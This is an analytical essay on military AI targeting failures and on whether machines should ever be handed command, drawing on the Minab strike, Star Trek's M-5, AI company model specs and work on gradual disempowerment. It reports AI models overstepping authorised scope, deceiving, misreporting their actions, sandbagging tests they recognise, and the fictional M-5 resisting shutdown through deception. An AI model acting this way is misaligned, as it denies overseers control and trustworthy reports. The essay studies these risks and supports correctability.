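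The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving them more involvement and control. It also noted that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew would have had a minute to tell them apart.

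John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, thought the Army had drilled its crews in routines when they needed expertise. If so, giving crews more control, as the board recommended, was not enough, because a crew that can't recognise a false alarm will go on approving what the computer shows it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the people killed were children. Military Times gives at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

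Some of what went wrong is well documented. The school's building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from old intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry.

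Nobody has publicly established what part AI played. In September 2026, Bloomberg quoted officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. They said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays the report. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

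Earlier accounts blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who thought the site came from a list that human analysts had built over decades. An internet search would have found the school, and software that compares satellite images might have detected the new walls. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

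These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Some people could have entered the wrong label, and others could then have failed to question it because they expected Maven to flag any error. The second failure would be automation bias. An "approve" button offers little protection against this, because the approver sees no sign that anything needs checking.

However, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform contained such alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Better software would help if the staff were waiting for a warning that never came, but not if warnings came and a superior decided there was no time for them. Both may have happened, to different people or on different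 systems.

EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. That could mean Maven found the building itself or only passed on an entry from the old list. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but it was still unpublished on 23 October 2026.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added tools that recheck the data behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found anomalies. This is encouraging, but the account is anonymous and doesn't include how many bad entries the tools missed. The tools also give staff who already expected Maven to catch stale data more reason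 to expect it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The second case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

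Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

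This account comes entirely from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

If the account is right, people made every important decision. The analyst chose to use a chatbot and to send out the report, and commanders chose to act on it. But the commanders who ordered the interception may not have known they were relying on a machine, because the report's standard format made it look as if someone had done the usual work. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen can at least decide how far to trust it.

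Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly say that human review worked in the end. It worked because somebody traced the claim to its source, which a person who merely approves the operation has no particular reason to do. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad officers never questioned where their data came from, with or without AI, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the government's systems said there was no single standard for checking what AI produces.

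### The military case for AI

None of this shows that armies would do better without such systems. Central Command's spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI does the first screening of incoming data, which frees analysts for "higher-level analysis and verification". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven could match the targeting work of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Whether this improves verification depends on what the people no longer needed for targeting do instead, because at least some of them might have noticed details such as a playground.

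Speed also protects troops. A mobile missile launcher that survives for another hour can use that time to fire at a base, and defenders may have only seconds to respond to a drone attack. Military Times reports that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has criticised how the Pentagon uses AI for targeting, told a congressional commission that AI can help set priorities in defending against drones and ballistic missiles. And American commanders expect China and other rivals to use AI whatever the United States does.

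People also make terrible mistakes without a machine's prompting. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other by a plane length or two (Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*). Investigators found that the captain had little idea what was going on around him and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). A computer that refused to fire on its own side's aircraft would have helped that night, although computers make this mistake too, as the Patriot did.

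Maven's clearest advantage over people is speed, and the evidence on its accuracy is weaker. Military Times cites Defense Department data that it correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers managed about 84 per cent. The system has probably improved since those tests, but an officer can't simply assume that it is more accurate than a person, as she could with a thoroughly tested collision-avoidance system.

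The argument from speed is strongest for incoming missiles and moving launchers. It hardly applies to the school in Minab, which had stood in the same place for years and which planners could have checked the week before without losing anything. A planner could argue that the strikes came in one day because an opening attack has to hit many places at once, before the enemy can hide, but the checks could still have been done earlier.

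More strikes also do not necessarily win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been hit within a month, yet nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone, but people, not Maven, decided that the number of targets mattered so much.

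### Command responsibility

International criminal law has a doctrine for holding commanders to account when others do the killing. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for her forces' crimes if

1. she had effective control over them,
2. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to, and
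3. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent the crimes, or to have them investigated and punished.

The United States isn't a party to the treaty, but customary law has similar rules. They fit the case of a general who hears that his soldiers are murdering prisoners and does nothing.

The doctrine of command responsibility suits machines badly. A commander can switch Maven off, but she can't order it to be more careful and expect it to understand. She may know that one entry in 200 on her list is wrong without knowing which, whereas the doctrine requires that she knew, or had reason to know, that her forces were committing crimes. It also requires a crime by someone under her command, which can leave a legal responsibility gap. If a program ranks a school as a naval building and an officer approves the strike in good faith, the program can't commit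 a crime and the officer probably hasn't, so their superior had no crime to prevent or punish.

Other rules still apply to the commander. The law of war requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and that duty is her own. A state can also be responsible when no individual is. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, a finding the White House dismissed. To convict an officer, however, a court would have to identify one and prove her state of mind.

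What commanders knew may therefore matter more than who approved the strike. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored warnings about old data, those officials will find it hard to claim an honest mistake. After Minab, no commander of such a campaign can plausibly claim to have had no reason to worry about an outdated list, and publishing the investigation would make that claim even less plausible.

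Recording when staff use an AI system would also help, because without those records a commander can't learn how often the system misleads them. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, and *The Independent* asked about a deadly airstrike, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes (Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)).

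### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. A commander may exercise her judgement by deciding to switch on a ship's automatic defences in a particular place and for a limited time, and the guns may then fire at incoming missiles without further approval. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the level of human judgement that suits a gun with four seconds to stop a missile would be reckless for a weapon that hunts for people in a town. The directive also calls for realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials.

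The phrase is flexible because it sets no minimum time or error rate, but this means two officers could disagree about whether 86 seconds is enough. It is also written for weapons. At Minab, the weapon was a Tomahawk that flew to the coordinates people had given it. The problem was how they had arrived at those coordinates, so even perfect compliance in the missile's design would have made no difference.

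At the congressional hearing where Feldstein spoke, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties say whether AI was involved. Both requests are modest, but the Pentagon would need staff to meet them. In May 2026, its inspector general found that it had lost or reassigned people who worked on preventing civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for data on civilian harm.

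*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause covering every target could be dangerous in the middle of a war. A pause covering only fixed targets with intelligence more than, say, two years old would be much less risky, and after Minab it would have covered the right targets.

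An army could also use planted faults to test its reviewers before a war. If it hid 50 schools and clinics with outdated military labels in a list of 1,000 targets, and officers working at combat speed rejected only 15 of them, the commander would know that reviewers catch about 30 per cent of such errors. The commander could then decide whether to slow down or add staff. Without a test like this, the schedule determines what counts as "appropriate".

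### The Geneva talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva that November, the treaty's members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reports. The group may recommend a binding protocol, but it has no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

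Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, and it pointed out that a month earlier 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Both descriptions are fair, because the members have agreed to produce a text but it could still be voluntary.

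Even a strong treaty might not have applied at Minab. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a system like Maven recommends targets for people to approve. Unless the experts extend the treaty to such systems, a military could avoid it by having an officer give final approval, even if she has little time or information to judge the target.

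## Should command be handed over if the machine is better?

An officer who approves strikes faster than she can check them has already lost most of her control. Her army could give her more time, or it could accept that she adds little and let the machine command. Handing command to Maven would be reckless, since nobody has shown that it identifies targets better than soldiers do. But if a machine did command better, keeping the officer in charge would also lead to avoidable deaths.

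### The case for handing over

The argument runs as follows.

1. Command exists to serve the people who depend on it, not the person who holds it.
2. The machine would serve those people better than any human commander available.
3. No other reason is strong enough to outweigh the lives lost by refusing.
4. Therefore, the machine should command.

Suppose 12 people a year die on a ferry company's ships under human captains, and four would die if machines were in command. Every year the company keeps its captains, about eight people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can say which of the 12 they were, so they are easy to overlook. A captain who kept command because she had earned it or loved it would be putting her career ahead of their lives.

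The M-5 uses this argument to defend itself. In the dialogue that *Star Trek Re-Watch* reproduces, it tells Kirk that it will replace people so that they need not risk death in space. That is a respectable reason, but the M-5 then concludes that it must survive to keep protecting people, even though it is killing them to do so.

Letting the master keep command while the machine makes most decisions doesn't fully answer the argument for handing command over, because a master who can overrule a better machine whenever she likes tends to add more errors than she removes.

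The first premise is true of a ferry, whose passengers mainly want to arrive alive, so in that case the argument depends on the other two premises. The first premise is less clearly true of a country, whose citizens may want to govern themselves even if someone else would do it slightly better.

### Does a good record show that the machine would command well?

A machine can do well in trials that leave out part of its job. Eugene Myers, in *Star Trek Re-Watch*, asks how the M-5 would have handled a first meeting with an alien species or a diplomatic negotiation. The M-5's drills included neither of these parts of a starship captain's job.

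The machine may also have the wrong aim, which is harder to detect. For example, a navigation program might be trained to keep insurance claims low. On the trial route, everyone who is hurt makes a claim, so fewer claims mean fewer injuries, and the program appears designed to prevent injuries. On another coast, where fishermen rarely make claims, it may pass much closer to their boats.

More trials of the same kind would not reveal the fault. If the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the program has the wrong aim, and the program would be equally safe on ordinary voyages with either aim, her estimate should be the same after a thousand safe voyages. She could learn more from a single voyage past boats whose owners never claim.

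AI developers now face this problem. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't put a model into every situation it might meet. It relies on tests in narrower settings, and says that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar ones is a central research question. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave more carefully as a result.

Models that notice they are being tested do not always behave better in the test. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were of some help in comparing models, though they are less help in deciding whether any of them is good enough to command.

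### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a version of its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking for instructions. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests described its actions inaccurately.

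GPT-6.1 was nevertheless better at complex tasks than before and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is hard because some obstacles are there on purpose. A program that can't get a berth because the port's booking system has crashed should keep trying, but it should stop if the harbour master has closed the port. A test that counts only ships berthed would reward it for pushing on in both cases.

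OpenAI has published little about these tests, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped or how serious the cases were. But the company gave up a planned launch over them and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. The episode shows that one update can improve a model's results and make it worse at respecting limits, when a commander needs both good results and respect for limits. It doesn't show that better models always obey less.

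Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much the answer depends on the test. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs the model did so after reading that everything not on a list was out of bounds. Sometimes it recognised that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

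Both findings could be right. The institute switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, tested a particular kind of task, and noted that the model may have realised that nothing in the exercise was real. But a shipowner deciding which model to put in charge would have thought the new one safer after reading only OpenAI's result, and less safe after reading only the institute's.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the two models had similar results on most tests of whether they behave as intended. The new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz, a critic of AI companies' safety work, argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because scores are less reliable when models recognise tests.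 OpenAI's finding about real use suggests that he may be too pessimistic, but it came from comparing models on warnings, not from watching one run a fleet.

Human captains are also hard to test. A company promotes a mate after a few years' service and some examinations, and sometimes learns only later that he has a drinking problem. It accepts this risk partly because it has long experience of what goes wrong with captains, and partly because a bad captain endangers only one ship, while a program with the wrong aim may command two hundred. The second premise could still become true of some machine, but the owner would need evidence of what it does when its orders prevent a better result, as well as how often it succeeds.

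### Spock's argument from loyalty

Spock calls computers "excellent and efficient servants". Even if the machine would command better, he would object that a starship also runs on loyalty to one man.

Loyalty to a human captain could matter because it improves results. People may work harder, or take a risk they would otherwise refuse, for a captain who has earned it. If so, a fair trial would show the difference, because a crew that worked half-heartedly for the machine would do worse. If the crew did just as well under the machine, this argument for a human captain would fail. Loyalty can also do harm, since a loyal crew may follow a bad captain or hide his mistakes, and passengers who owe him no loyalty could drown as a result.

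Spock may instead mean that loyalty is mutual. A captain who shares the danger has a reason not to risk her crew's lives needlessly, and they know it. The M-5 can order someone to his death without risking anything that matters to him. This is a loss, but soldiers obey a general at headquarters who doesn't share their danger either. If eight more people a year survive under the machine, that is better evidence of protection than a captain's affection would be.

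Kirk's final gamble worked because he knew Wesley, and a machine with no such relationships would have had less basis for predicting what Wesley would do. That is a reason to have people handle dealings between commanders, where each has to guess what the other will do, but it has little bearing on whether a person or a machine should dock the ship.

### Legitimacy

The legal philosopher John Danaher raises a different objection to rule by machines in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). The paper considers the growing reliance on algorithms in public decisions, such as those of courts, legislatures and government offices. Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund held that being right doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to rule, just as knowing better than her neighbour what he should eat doesn't entitle a doctor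 to control his diet.

Danaher thinks algorithms create a similar threat. In his view, public decisions need more than good outcomes. The people who live under them should also be able to take part in making them and understand the reasons for them, which they can't do if a system reaches its decisions in ways nobody can follow. He considers two remedies. One, which he calls resistance, is to limit the use of such systems. The other, accommodation, is to find ways for people to keep up with them, which might include enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either would work without risking other things people value.

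The objection is strongest for governments, since citizens can't easily leave. A sailor who signs on to a cargo ship has never had a vote on the course, and he can look for another ship. Still, a parliament could authorise a machine to set priorities for flood rescue, for example, giving it the same kind of mandate as an agency. But that mandate means less if voters can't understand what the machine is doing well enough to know when to withdraw its authority.

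People in authority also make decisions whose reasoning nobody can follow. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a computer's risk score and could depart from it. They used that discretion in racially patterned ways, even when defendants had identical scores. The system did not ensure that anyone, including a defendant given a longer sentence, could check a judge's reasons in a particular case. Economists found the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

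Legitimacy requires that the people affected can demand reasons, object, and change who or what decides. Having a human decide doesn't guarantee this, and a machine might be set up to provide some of it. But a machine that nobody could vote out would not be legitimate, however good its decisions were.

### Someone to answer for the result

If machines leave a responsibility gap, people who hand over command lose someone they could hold to account.

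An accountable captain is worth having, but passengers' safety can matter more. Few parents would put their child on a ship where the child was more likely to drown just so that someone could be blamed afterwards. A director of the ferry company could still answer for having put the machine in charge, as long as she had the power to remove it.

Without that power, she would be answering for a ship she couldn't stop, as Kirk was. The need for someone answerable therefore allows machine command only if someone can take it back.

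### What if nobody can take command back?

The chance of a hidden fault matters far more if the handover is permanent. In the ferry example, the machine would save 80 lives over ten years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the trials missed a fault, in which case the machine saves nobody. If the company can take command back, the fault kills 100 people before the company does so. If it can't, the fault kills 2,000. Suppose also that two more years of testing would cut the chance of a fault to 1 per cent.

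| Choice | Average lives saved over ten years, compared with keeping human masters |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, with a way back | 71 |
| Test for two years, then hand over, with a way back | 62 |
| Test for two years, then hand over, with no way back | 43 |
| Hand over now, with no way back | −24 |

Being able to reverse the handover protects the company if it goes wrong, and is also a reason to begin earlier. An irreversible handover now is worse than keeping the human masters, but becomes a good choice after two years of testing. If the company can reverse the handover, starting at once is better, because the extra testing prevents too few deaths to make up for those that happen while it is under way.

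Someone who favours handing over can fairly reply that refusing also does irreversible harm. In this example, 16 people die because the handover waits for two years of testing. Human commanders can also cause irreversible harm, as a Soviet general might have in 1983 if he had believed the satellites. And testing could go on indefinitely, because the owner can always ask for another year. She should decide beforehand which results would satisfy her and publish that standard, so that she can't keep raising it to protect her captains' jobs.

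The probabilities are the weak point of any such calculation, because nobody knows whether a new machine's chance of a hidden fault is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, handing over command immediately would save about 70 lives on average, even if the handover could not be reversed. The possible loss matters just as much, and it depends on what the machine commands. A wrong guess might kill 2,000 people at a ferry company but could kill millions if the machine commanded an army.

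### Command can pass without a decision

The company may hand over command without ever doing this calculation. In the first year, the master reads the program's proposed route and sometimes changes it. The program does well, so the company lets it draw up the timetable too, and then decide which ships sail in bad weather. By the eighth year, the program is choosing the aims and setting the limits, although nobody has voted to give it command and the master still signs the log.

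Each step makes it harder to go back. A run of good years makes anyone who wants to reverse the arrangement look foolish. Competitors who use similar programs have cut their prices, so a company that returned to human planning would lose customers. The officers who used to plan voyages have retired, and their successors never learned how. Going back in the second year might cause a few weeks of confusion, but by the tenth the company might not find anyone who can do the planning.

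Robert Sparrow, who wrote about responsibility for autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*, expects something similar in armies. The military writer Paul Scharre had popularised the idea of "centaur" teams, in which a human directs machines, like the human head on a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) think future teams are more likely to resemble the minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body. People would fight under the control, supervision or command of an AI system.

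Their reason, as summarised by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, is that AI is better at the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones. Software might work out from a dozen drone feeds which house the enemy is in, while a robot struggles on a staircase full of rubble. An army that wants to win would then have the software choose the house and soldiers climb the stairs. A lieutenant might still give the order, but she would be relaying the software's decision.

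The prediction depends on a comparison that may change, because robots are improving too. It also fits infantry better than air or naval forces, whose machines don't have to walk. And choosing a house is a decision within a battle, not command of a war. Still, soldiers who get used to obeying software in one battle may find it natural to let it decide where to fight the next, particularly if the enemy's software already makes that decision.

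Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of that work, the government needs them less and can ignore them more. Economic, political and cultural changes could reinforce one another until people lost their influence and couldn't get it back. This can happen even if no AI seeks power, as long as each employer, voter and general finds it sensible to rely on AI a little more.

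Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to keep AI under control, doubted that this would happen if developers could make each system faithfully carry out its users' intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. Kulveit's side can reply that a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Every shipowner may know that the industry is losing the ability to sail without the programs and still use them because the others do.

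The treatment of pensioners is another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them with great care because they vote and own property, which shows that laws can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet tested whether those laws would hold if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but cannot say how fast it would work or how often societies would notice it in time.

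The shelved model is modest evidence that a company can step back. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But GPT-6.2 came out within two months, days before OpenAI's main rival was due to list its shares, and OpenAI advertised it as outperforming that rival's best model. Withholding a product that nobody uses yet is also much easier than withdrawing one that runs customers' ships.

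### Narrow and temporary command

An owner can give the machine a narrow job, such as choosing routes within limits the master sets, rather than refusing it or handing over everything. The master stays in command, and the passengers get most of the benefit of better steering.

The machine has to respect the limits, which GPT-6.1 did not do reliably, and it has to understand them. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. Lumbroso argues that an agent given an order without its reason can't tell which departures from the wording would serve the order's purpose. If the user had said "Send no messages, because people are asleep," the agent might have seen that security alerts were an exception.

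An owner can also limit a machine physically. An autopilot with no connection to the engines can't speed up, however it interprets its orders. Physical limits also block useful actions, such as speeding up to avoid a collision, but they don't depend on the program's good judgement about its own authority.

The owner can give the machine command for a fixed period, such as six months, after which it lapses unless someone renews it. Usually, the machine instead keeps command until somebody objects. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a version of this limit. It says an agent working by itself should have an agreed scope that includes a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which it stops until someone authorises it again.

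Renewing a time limit can easily become a formality, signed every six months. The renewal would mean more if the company first had to run a few voyages in good weather without the program and compare the results. These voyages would also show whether the company still had people who could take back command, while there was still time to retrain somebody if it didn't. The limit must also never expire during a manoeuvre, so the program should first bring the ship to a safe stop or into calm water.

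Kirk had a switch to turn off the M-5, but nobody had tested it when the M-5 resisted. A company could take control back from its program at a random moment every week. After 59 successes in a row, it could be 95 per cent sure that the method fails less than one time in 20. This would usefully test the wiring and the officers, who would have to steer the ship each time, but it wouldn't show what happens if the program resists. The M-5 left its old circuits looking active so that Spock and the engineer would waste time on them, and a test with a cooperative machine can't reveal such a tactic. Security testers would have to try taking control back, in a simulator, from a program instructed to keep it.

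### Machines that accept correction

Developers have tried to make resistance less likely by training models to accept human control. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of AI development. Claude may argue, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to avoid being corrected or shut down. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that models should not treat their own survival or evading shutdown as goals.

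Under these rules, the M-5 should give way to Kirk even if its judgement is better than his. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken values and not know it. The M-5 was confident that it was protecting people, but a machine with bad aims would be just as confident as one with good aims, so its confidence isn't evidence that its aims are good. If the machine gives way, people lose some of the benefit of its better judgement when it is right, but they may avoid a disaster when its aims are wrong.

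This reasoning works best when people seldom use the power. A master who overrides a better navigator 20 times a day will do harm. Stopping a program for a week because it has begun to pass too close to small boats is different, since she can base that decision on the program's record. Anthropic presents the current arrangement as temporary, saying it expects to give its models more freedom as people find better ways to establish trust.

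A machine that accepts correction also gives power to whoever corrects it. A general planning a coup with an army of obedient machines would not have to persuade any soldiers. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Allowing a machine to refuse orders but not to resist correction is meant to guard against both a bad machine and a bad commander. But the machine still has to judge what is illegitimate, and it could get that wrong.

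The larger difficulty is that training may not produce the behavior a developer sets out in a document. OpenAI already had its Model Spec when GPT-6.1 failed to stay within scope. A commander should therefore treat such rules as a manufacturer's description and look for tests of whether the machine follows them.

Machines can make those tests easier by reporting their uncertainty in a form that someone can check. Lumbroso notes that a person who understands nothing can still approve or reject a machine's work. He wants each important decision to come with the condition under which the machine would have chosen differently. A routing program that proposes a 60-mile detour would have to add something like "because the forecast waves exceed six metres; below four, take the direct route". An inspector could then change the forecast in a simulator. If the program still took the detour in calm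 water, its stated reason was false, and she might suspect that the real reason was the fee the detour saved the owner. Lumbroso also describes a rule that every report of finished work must list what the machine did not verify. GPT-6.2 would need such a rule if it tends to leave out obstacles.

His evidence that people can work this way is thin. He describes three projects of his own, including a mobile app whose code he never had to read, because he could check whether the app did what he wanted and ask for the reasons behind each choice. He calls the projects illustrations, and accepts that a skilled person might have got good results from a capable model anyway. He could also judge the app by using it for five minutes, while a captain can't try out a decision to sail into a storm before committing to it.

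All of these arrangements give up some of the machine's benefit. If the ferry company's program would save eight lives a year in full command, but saves six within narrow limits and with regular drills, the company is giving up two lives a year to keep the ability to take back command. That may be justified, given how much harm an irreversible mistake could do. But the company should publish the figure each year and say what evidence would lead it to widen the limits, because passengers put at risk by its caution have as much right to an explanation as those a handover would put at risk.
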